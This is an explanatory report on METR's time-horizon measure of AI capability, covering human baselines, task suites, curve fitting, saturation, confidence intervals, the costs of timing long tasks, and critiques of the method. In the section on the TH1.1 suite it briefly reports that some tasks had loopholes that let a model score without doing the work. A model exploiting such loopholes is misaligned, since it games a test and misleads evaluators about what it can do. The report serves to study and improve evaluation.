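# Forecasting AI capabilities when no human has been timed on tasks that long

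## How AI ability is measured in hours of human work

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability in units of human working time. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and then plotted new models' horizons against their release dates. The graph circulated widely, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development.

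The measure depends on knowing how long people take to do a task. By 2026 the strongest models were completing tasks longer than the ones researchers routinely time people on, so a claim that a model can do a week's work now rests on estimates, conversions or extrapolation. All of these start from METR's original method.

### Why percentage scores do not carry across years

Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the percentage a model completes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that models usually do badly on a benchmark when it comes out. Developers then improve the models, and scores eventually reach 100 percent or stall just below it because some of the questions contain errors. Evaluators call this saturation. After that, scores no longer measure how much models improve.

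Benchmark scores bunch together at both the top and the bottom of the scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, gives an example of both problems. GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored 100 percent on a set of very short tasks. On a set of longer tasks they scored 23, 54 and 58 percent, and the much older GPT-3 scored zero. Neither set of tasks shows how far apart GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are. Benchmark builders make scores harder to interpret when they deliberately pick questions that the best models of the day get wrong, because the scores then depend partly on which models existed at the time.

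Before 2025, anyone tracking AI progress over many years had to compare benchmarks from different years and judge informally how much harder the later ones were. METR instead assigned each task a human time, which is the measured or estimated time a skilled person takes to complete it. Human time doesn't depend on any AI model, and it puts three-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale.

Time is not the obvious measure of AI ability because, as Rein pointed out, people normally call one system smarter than another if it solves problems that fewer humans can solve. By that standard the models of 2025 were very smart, since they could do Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein suspects that the time a task takes people who already have the expertise tracks something like the number of actions it requires. The interviewer,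 Daniel Filan, objected that a simple differential equation seems harder than multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, even though someone who knows how can solve the equation about as fast as most people can do the multiplication. Rein granted the point but said that METR wanted to factor expertise out.

On METR's tasks, human time predicts models' success fairly well. Kwa and colleagues regressed models' success rates on the logarithm of human time and got an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed a later and larger set of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

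### The tasks and the people who did them

METR's first task suite (the fixed collection on which it tests models), known as TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources.

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure models as weak as GPT-2. In one task, the model must choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The correct answer is "credentials.txt".

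Another 97 tasks came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the solver works out from sample files how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a Python script to do it.

The remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. In one, the solver receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words) and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

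Every task has written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a threshold for success. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run many models many times, but it excludes most work whose quality only a person can judge.

The human times come mainly from baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people given the same instructions as the AI. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. On HCAST, it recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web app, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much when a task takes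 two seconds. Altogether, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines and 2,529 hours of work.

METR combines several people's times on a task into one figure by taking the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people finish a task in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary mean is 3 hours 20 minutes, while the geometric mean is the cube root of 8, or 2 hours. Completion times tend to have a long tail of very slow attempts, and the geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean does.

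METR counts only successful attempts when it measures how long a task takes people, which is the most debatable step in the procedure. Of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 succeeded. METR dropped the rest because many contractors lacked the right expertise or gave up early, and the payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But if some people fail because a task is truly hard, the successful times understate its length. Kwa and colleagues expect this to affect long tasks most, since people often failed more than half of their attempts at them. When they computed a time horizon for the contractors as if they were AI models, including failures, it was about an hour and a half, although METR had paid for up to eight hours per task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) put the failed attempts back into the human times in *Robustness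 check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

Some tasks have no usable baseline, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. For 21 such tasks in the original suite, METR's researchers estimated the human time. In this report, a timed task is one whose human time comes from successful baselines, and an estimated task is one whose human time comes from somebody's judgement. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026, are estimated.

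### From passes and failures to a time horizon

With the human times in place, METR ran each model about eight times on every task. The model worked inside a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands and see what happens, and each run ended as a pass or a failure. METR then fitted a success curve for each model, relating a task's human time to the model's chance of completing it:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (ln h − ln t)))

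P(success) is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, in the same unit as t. The slope b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The function ln is the natural logarithm, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When t equals h, the difference of logarithms is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the chance of success is 50 percent.

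A computer estimates h and b by searching for the pair of values that makes the recorded passes and failures most probable. METR (2026) details this procedure in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, form a family, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n so that large families do not dominate the fit.

For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so h is 137 minutes. Finding b takes a second point on the curve. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reports from METR's evaluation that GPT-5 has an 80 percent chance of completing a 25-minute task. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so b (ln 137 − ln 25) must equal ln 4, which gives b = 1.386 / 1.701, or 0.815.

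For a task that takes a person one hour, the difference ln 137 − ln 60 is 0.826, and multiplying by b gives 0.673. Then exp(−0.673) is 0.510, and 1 / 1.510 is 0.66, so GPT-5 has a 66 percent chance of succeeding. The same steps for a five-minute task and an eight-hour task give the other rows.

| Human time t | ln h − ln t | Multiplied by b | exp of minus that | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
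| 5 minutes | 3.311 | 2.698 | 0.067 | 94% |
| 60 minutes | 0.826 | 0.673 | 0.510 | 66% |
| 480 minutes | −1.254 | −1.022 | 2.778 | 26% |

A model's success rate at a given task length is an average, and its success rate on a single task can be far from it. According to METR, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent figure is therefore less useful than it might seem for predicting whether a model can do a particular two-hour task.

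Using this method, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 39 minutes for o1 and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). They trust the trend across models more than any single estimate. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon goes up, but the ratios between models change much less.

### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. Many people misread it as how long an AI can work on its own. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. Running unattended for ten hours does not show that an agent has a ten-hour horizon. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, listed this misreading first in a January note on the measure's limitations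 from METR (2026), and described the horizon as an amount of serial human labour.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an office worker's day of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The human in the definition is also a newcomer, closer to a freelancer on the first day than to an employee who knows the project. Knowing the project can make a large difference. Kwa and colleagues gave a contractor a small repair to METR's own code that had taken the maintainer 5 minutes, and the contractor needed 81. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* nonetheless describes people posting the graph with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge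 workers.

Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is, on METR's definition, a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish in an hour. In the long tasks METR has in mind, each step depends on the last, as when debugging a complex system where every repair exposes a new fault.

### The need for people who have finished the task

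To establish that a model has a horizon of forty hours, an evaluator needs many forty-hour tasks that the model completes about half the time, and timings of people who have finished those tasks. Kwa and colleagues warned in 2025 that collecting such long baselines could be impractical. In TH1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none of them exceeds 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the long tasks more often have guessed times than measured ones. By March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. Its newest suite, TH2, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*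 (2026) describes those lengths as estimates. The method depends on human timings, and the strongest models can now do tasks that hardly anyone has finished while being timed.

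## Checking whether a task suite still measures the model

A task suite can measure a model's time horizon only if it has tasks on both sides of that horizon, some that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. A suite's measured range is the span of human completion times over which it has enough sound tasks to support an estimate. A suite becomes saturated when models move past the top of that range, but saturation looks different than it does on an ordinary benchmark. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares METR's suite with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. On METR's suite, the estimated horizon keeps rising while the uncertainty around it grows. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting success curve would give it an infinite horizon.

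A forecaster can check a claimed horizon by counting the tasks near that length, reading its confidence interval, refitting the curve, and looking up whether the evaluator still endorses the number.

### Counting the tasks near the claimed horizon

With its TH1.1 suite of January 2026, METR tried to raise the top of the measured range. It added 73 HCAST tasks to the original suite, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The resulting suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. According to The Decoder, METR classifies five of the 228 tasks as 16 hours or longer.

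| Human time | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 197 |
| 8 hours to under 16 hours | 26 |
| 16 to 30 hours | 5 |
| Over 30 hours | 0 |

For a model with a two-hour horizon, the suite has at least 31 tasks that are four or more times as long as the horizon. For a model with a 20-hour horizon, at most five tasks are longer than the horizon. If there are five, one more pass raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Tasks also vary in topic and tidiness. If most of the longest ones are of a kind that a particular model is good at, its horizon will look longer than it would on a more varied set.

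Adding tasks helps much more than running the model more often on the same few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's sets of repeated runs, one set for each model on each task. If the success curve were right and the runs were independent, about 60 percent of these sets should have been all passes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Eight runs on each of five long tasks therefore provide much less information than 40 independent observations.

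### Reading the confidence interval

METR gives each horizon a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the sampling of tasks and runs. It computes the interval by bootstrapping. It draws a new suite at random from the existing one, choosing first among task families, then among the tasks in each family, then among the runs on each task. Some items are drawn more than once and others not at all. METR then fits a new curve to the resampled data, records the horizon, and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the recorded horizons.

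In its January note on limitations, METR wrote that its intervals usually extend about a factor of two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR measured in December 2025, had a much wider interval on the original suite. Kwa wrote in the note that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. The larger suite narrowed that interval considerably, but when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra.

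| Model and suite | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 5.5 |

The upper end for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from the shape of the fitted curve and not from direct tests on tasks that long. An upper end beyond the longest task is a clear sign of saturation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described TH1.1 as "nearly saturated".

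The interval shows only how much the horizon might have differed if METR had picked other tasks of the same general kind and run the model again. It doesn't allow for a badly chosen curve or a mistake in the analysis, and it treats every human time as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including random error in the human times widens the intervals by 14 percent, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The interval also doesn't show whether a model would do equally well on work unlike METR's tasks.

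METR's move to TH1.1 shows how much a change of tasks can shift the figures. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while one version of GPT-4's fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of such changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller share to its new testing software. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals, though the GPT-4 estimate was just below its old lower bound of 4.0 minutes. The intervals are meant to allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 in some form, so this agreement is weaker support for the intervals than it seems.

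### Refitting the curve

A time horizon estimate based on plenty of data should change little when an analyst fits a different reasonable curve. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can test this. Barry did this test for METR in March 2026, shortly after METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure.

Until 3 March, METR's program for fitting h and b also applied a penalty proportional to the square of the slope b. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a fitted model from following noise in the data. Here it made every success curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on earlier models. METR researcher Joel Becker had told Lee in an interview that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours; the corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes.

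Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the same data. One used a single slope for all models, whereas METR normally estimates one for each. Another assumed that a model always has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing, however easy the task. Others used curves that approach 100 percent more slowly, or smoothed the success rates without assuming any formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and 2 in the 80 percent horizon. The estimates for most other models varied less.

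To see which method predicts best, Barry repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest of a model's results, and compared its predictions with the model's actual results on that family. The single-slope curve had the lowest error on both of Barry's measures. Nguyen and Fithian later found that it also beat METR's standard curve on 11 of their 12 measures. With the single slope, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours, about 30 percent below the published figure.

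Changing which tasks were included had an even larger effect. About 15 percent of TH1.1 is public, so a model may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. When METR dropped the public tasks, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at one of them, training a small chat model, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50 percent to 86–100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, which are the kind RE-Bench contains. The results are therefore probably genuine, but a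 handful of tasks of one type accounts for nearly five of the twelve hours. Before the correction, Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could turn 14 and a half hours into something like 8 or 20.

Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and points out that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published interval. That is easy when the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models, which is more informative. They suggest that 12 hours is too high for Opus 4.6, although Barry did not account for people's failed attempts, and doing so would raise the estimate.

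### Why failing easy tasks can raise the estimate

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all of those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to a little over two hours.

This happens because the fitting procedure heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Each run adds a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the curve gave to the actual outcome. When a model fails a task, the penalty is 0.7 if the curve gave it a 50 percent chance of success and 6.9, about ten times as much, if the curve gave it a 99.9 percent chance. A few failures on very short tasks are therefore enough to produce a curve that gives the model lower chances of success on short tasks.

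The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and b, so it can't dip at the short end and stay the same everywhere else. To predict less success on short tasks, it has to become shallower overall, which raises its predictions for very long tasks even though the model's results on them haven't changed.

Two points determine the curve, so the 50 and 80 percent horizons are enough to approximately reconstruct both of Barry's fits. The table uses 80 percent horizons of 70 minutes for the real results and two hours for the altered ones.

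| Human time of task | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, short failures changed to successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The two curves cross at 5 hours 20 minutes. The curve fitted to the real results is flatter, so it predicts less success on tasks shorter than that and more on longer ones. Both curves fall to 50 percent beyond the crossing, so the flatter one does so at a longer task length. Longer tasks would normally prevent this, because a curve that predicted too much success on them would fit their results poorly. But TH1.1 has few tasks above 16 hours and none above 30, so its data barely constrain the curve at those lengths.

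METR's mistaken penalty also flattened the curves, which tended to lower the 50 percent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Changing the short-task failures substantially changed the estimate only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of what the suite can measure. An analyst can quickly check any long horizon by changing the short-task results in the same way. If changes on ten-minute tasks move a twelve-hour estimate by hours, the suite has too few long tasks to estimate the horizon reliably.

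### Checking whether the evaluator still stands behind the number

A published horizon can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. METR lists dated updates on its results page, and the entry for 3 March 2026 records the regularisation correction. Anyone who copied a recent model's figure in February may have one that METR has since lowered.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its results page. The Decoder reported that METR placed the model "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". METR called measurements above 16 hours "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage", and it does not give precise estimates for models in that range. Only five tasks in the suite are that long, which is consistent with the cut-off. A chart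 can still show a point above 16 hours, but the point isn't precise enough for a forecaster to read an exact number from it.

In September 2026 the Mythos Preview entry was still the latest on METR's list, and METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says it publishes an estimate once a model is public and it is confident in the figure, but also that it has limited capacity and sometimes skips models. A single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A missing figure is therefore not evidence that a model was too strong for the suite or that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. However, a trend fitted to METR's published points that autumn would have left out several newer models.

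### What a saturated suite can still show

A task suite that can't pin down a model's horizon can often still give a lower bound. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and the refits mostly agree with that figure. In the least favourable combination that METR reported, Barry used only private tasks, assumed that a model always has some chance of failing, and adjusted for error in the human times. The horizon still came to 5 hours 9 minutes. It is therefore much safer to claim that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of at least about five hours on tasks like METR's than to claim that its horizon is twelve hours. The lower bound is firmer because nearly 200 tasks are shorter than eight hours, while the upper end depends on a few long ones.

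Some comparisons between models also remain informative, because a quirk in the tasks tends to shift all the models' horizons together. METR says relative comparisons are a bit less uncertain than individual horizon estimates. An evaluator can also compare results task by task, without using the curve. Opus 4.5 failed at least once on six public tasks. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them, and both models always failed the sixth. This is good evidence of improvement on those five tasks, and it doesn't depend on how long they take people.

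The size of the improvement is much less certain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. A doubling in two months would be far faster than the earlier trend, but Lee concludes that the data cannot show whether progress sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. Small differences are even less meaningful. Even before Opus 4.6, METR advised in its January note against caring whether a model is just behind the leader or 10 or 20 percent ahead of it.

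Saturation also makes forecasts hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance of exceeding 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of exceeding 40. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from well below 15 hours to well above 40, so the measurement alone couldn't show whether the model had passed her end-of-year figure or was far short of it.

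The trend through older models is more reliable, because most of their horizons lie where the suite has many tasks. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways and found that the doubling time, the time it takes the best measured horizon to double, never changed by more than 10 percent. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1, probably because the added tasks differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

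None of these checks can establish an upper limit for a model that completes most of the longest tasks, or rank two such models. That requires longer tasks. METR added some in TH2, but the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

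## Timing people on tasks that take days

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. The original suite had six timed tasks of that length, so METR added long tasks without adding any timings for them. The five timed tasks in TH1.1 are probably the RE-Bench problems, because TH1.1 contains exactly five of those, and Kwa and colleagues mention six when they describe the original timings. METR counts a RE-Bench problem as eight hours long because it gave people eight hours to work on it. If these are the five, METR did not base the length of any of the 31 tasks on how long someone took to finish it.

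### How METR ran its timings

On HCAST, contractors worked in the same software environment as the AI agents until they reached a target score or gave up. METR paid them for at most eight hours per task, which by itself explains why so few timings run longer. METR banned AI tools on most tasks and threw out attempts in which contractors had broken the ban. The 286 usable successes came from about 460 attempts, a rate of 62 percent.

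RE-Bench drew on the same contractors and offered the same kind of bonuses, but gave everyone a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. They were allowed to use AI tools. There was no pass mark for people, so no success rate can be calculated. Roughly 100 of the combined 558 attempts were for RE-Bench, a figure obtained by subtracting the HCAST attempts from the total.

Nearly all of the paper's 2,529 hours of human work went into those 558 attempts, since the remaining tasks take seconds. The attempts averaged about four and a half hours each.

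### What thirty 40-hour tasks would cost

Suppose an evaluator wants three successful timings on each of thirty 40-hour tasks. One timing per task would be cheaper but less accurate. If one person's time is typically off by a factor of 2.3, about the spread between people that ErnestScribbler found, the geometric mean of three people's times is typically off by a factor of 1.6.

Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's measure, writes in Transformer that HCAST contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. The fastest person got a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

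Ninety successes at 40 hours each take 3,600 hours. The remaining hours depend on how many people fail and how long they work before failing. The table uses an assumed average of 20 hours per failed attempt.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Attempts | Hours worked | Hourly pay | Pay including bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 3,600 | $180,000–360,000 | $330,000–660,000 |
| Half | 180 | 5,400 | $270,000–540,000 | $383,000–765,000 |
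| A quarter | 360 | 9,000 | $450,000–900,000 | $544,000–1,088,000 |

The middle row is the most natural guess from METR's record, but the bottom row is quite possible, because contractors already failed more than half of their attempts at many of the longest HCAST tasks. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks, finding the people, reviewing the recordings and renting computers. For 160-hour tasks, the middle row would cost $1.5 million to $3.1 million.

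These are large sums for a non-profit. Kwa wrote in his January note for METR that building tasks and timing people were both so expensive that the team did only as much as it needed for a sufficiently robust result. Recruiting people may be harder than finding the money. Lee, who puts a single 160-hour attempt at $8,000 or more, doubts that METR could find experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs. Even at 40 hours, the middle row requires 180 attempts. By Witkin's count, only 140 people took part in HCAST, and they did about four tasks each. Four 40-hour tasks would take each person four working weeks, which few people with a job can give up.

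Some tasks also need rare expertise. In the AXRP interview, Rein described a task that requires finding two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint. The solver has to know the published attacks on MD5 and adapt the right one. Rein thought METR had never got a timing for it.

The expense affects which tasks get written. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because this reduces the expected cost of timing people. If one slip in the thirtieth hour can ruin an attempt, an evaluator has to pay for many more attempts per success.

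### Who does the task, and what they already know

Rein said that timing random people off the street would be useless, because those people don't do such tasks in real life. METR looks for people who would plausibly be hired to do them, but even these people vary widely in speed. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer. An evaluator who hires faster people gets shorter human times, and therefore a shorter time horizon for every model.

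Familiarity with the project matters at least as much as skill, and METR says its human times are probably too long because its contractors lacked that familiarity. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, people spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten.

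Witkin relies most on METR's test using repairs to its own code, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. He argues that if a task takes a contractor five hours but an expert one hour, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates what a model can replace.

That ratio probably doesn't carry over to long tasks. Four repairs have times for both groups. Maintainers took 5 minutes on three of them and 20 on the fourth, while contractors took 81, 69, 93 and 113 minutes. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a multiple of the maintainers' time. If contractors always needed 80 extra minutes, a task that took them five hours would take a maintainer about 3 hours 40 minutes. Four repairs are very little evidence, though. One contractor's solution wasn't good enough to use,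 another had a slightly different version of the task, and larger projects take longer to learn.

The same experiment gives a reason to use newcomers' times to predict what models can do. The models' results fitted the times of the contractors, who were new to the code, much better than the maintainers' times. For example, one repair was to add simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and three models failed it in about 30 runs. But estimating how much of an employee's day a model could take over requires the maintainers' times.

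### Pay, AI help and giving up

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR paid contractors by the hour when it was measuring how long they took. For a task that takes contractors four hours on average, at $75 an hour, the bonus for success is $150 and the bonus for being fastest is $300. A contractor who stretches the job by an hour earns another $75, and comes out ahead on average if the delay cuts the chance of winning the $300 by less than 25 percentage points.

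This assumes that the contractor has nothing else to do. Someone with another METR task waiting earns the same hourly rate on either task and reaches the next bonus sooner by hurrying. The quick guesses and early exits that Kwa and colleagues describe suggest that contractors did hurry. So hourly pay may have lengthened some successful attempts, but METR's account gives more reason to worry that people stopped too soon.

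The incentive to work slowly could be stronger on week-long tasks, since a contractor may only ever do one. Paying a flat fee only for success would remove that incentive, but perhaps half of the contractors would fail and go unpaid for a week's work. Few good engineers would accept that risk.

AI help shortens the time people take on a task, or raises their scores when the time is fixed. Kwa and colleagues say that the human scores on RE-Bench may be too high for this reason. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different benchmark, points out that such help lowers METR's horizons, because the model is compared with people who also had a model.

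How much AI speeds people up depends on which model they use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A human time measured with AI help would therefore have differed by a factor of 1.8 between the two models, and would need to be measured again after every strong release. Banning AI keeps timings from different years comparable, but a ban will be harder to enforce over forty hours than over four.

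A large advantage of RE-Bench's fixed time limit for long tasks is that every attempt that runs the full time produces a usable score. An evaluator could collect three scores on each of thirty 40-hour problems for 3,600 hours of work, with no failed attempts to pay for. But the evaluator would be choosing the 40-hour limit, so nobody would learn how long the problems take to finish. The pass mark would also depend on how good the participants were. If it were the average score, roughly half of the participants would themselves fail.

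### What a failed attempt shows

If an evaluator counts only successes, the recorded time comes from the faster or more capable people. Suppose five people would need 6, 9, 14, 22 and 40 hours to finish a task, but each is given only ten. Two succeed, and the geometric mean of their times, measured accurately, is 7.3 hours. If all five had kept going until they finished, the geometric mean would have been 14.6 hours, twice as long.

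A failed ten-hour attempt shows only that the task takes that person more than ten hours. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis, which would use "more than ten hours" as data. In the example, two people finished at 6 and 9 hours and three were unfinished at 10, so the analyst looks for the typical time that makes those results most probable. If individual times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a spread of a factor of 2.3, the estimate is about 14 hours, which is close to the true value even though nobody worked for more than ten.

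Rein and Kwa both mention survival analysis as a possible improvement, and Kwa says it would increase METR's estimates of task length. METR left out failed attempts partly because it was unsure why people failed, and partly because estimating how success depends on time spent would take many more attempts per task.

Survival analysis can handle people who quit out of boredom. If someone quits after two hours, the task still takes that person more than two hours, and the method gives such a short attempt little weight. It works poorly when people quit because they can tell they are nowhere near finishing. Those who quit at two hours are then slower than those who stay, so the estimated completion time is still too low. Quick wrong guesses are also a problem, since nobody knows how much longer a careful attempt would have taken. For long tasks, it would help to record why each person stopped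 and to pay people to continue up to a set limit.

Models' horizons rose by less than half when ErnestScribbler counted the failed human attempts in METR's data. METR has given the human success rates little prominence because, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

### Whether bad timings distort the trend

Witkin also objects to METR recruiting the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional contacts. He counts about three successful timings per task, many from the same people. (The average is nearly four without the 21 tasks that have no usable timing.) He argues that nobody can generalise from such a sample to software engineers, let alone to humans in general, and that proper confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous.

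METR did not comment on the article before publication, but its staff have addressed most of these points elsewhere. Kwa concedes in a January note that each timed task has few timings. He considers this statistically acceptable because the team simulated random errors in the human times and found that they had minimal effect on the long-run trend. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports him, as random error only slightly widened the intervals around the horizons. The sample is a much more serious problem for anyone who wants the absolute figure, because a bias shared across tasks doesn't average out, however many tasks there are.

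A common defence of METR is that a shared bias rescales every task time without changing the doubling time. Witkin replies that the bias may differ between short and long tasks. He argues that someone with the right background might finish a "long" task much faster but couldn't save much time on a three-minute one. Progress would then be slower than the graph suggests. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test it. If METR did, the long tasks would be longer than recorded, and progress would have been faster than the graph suggests.

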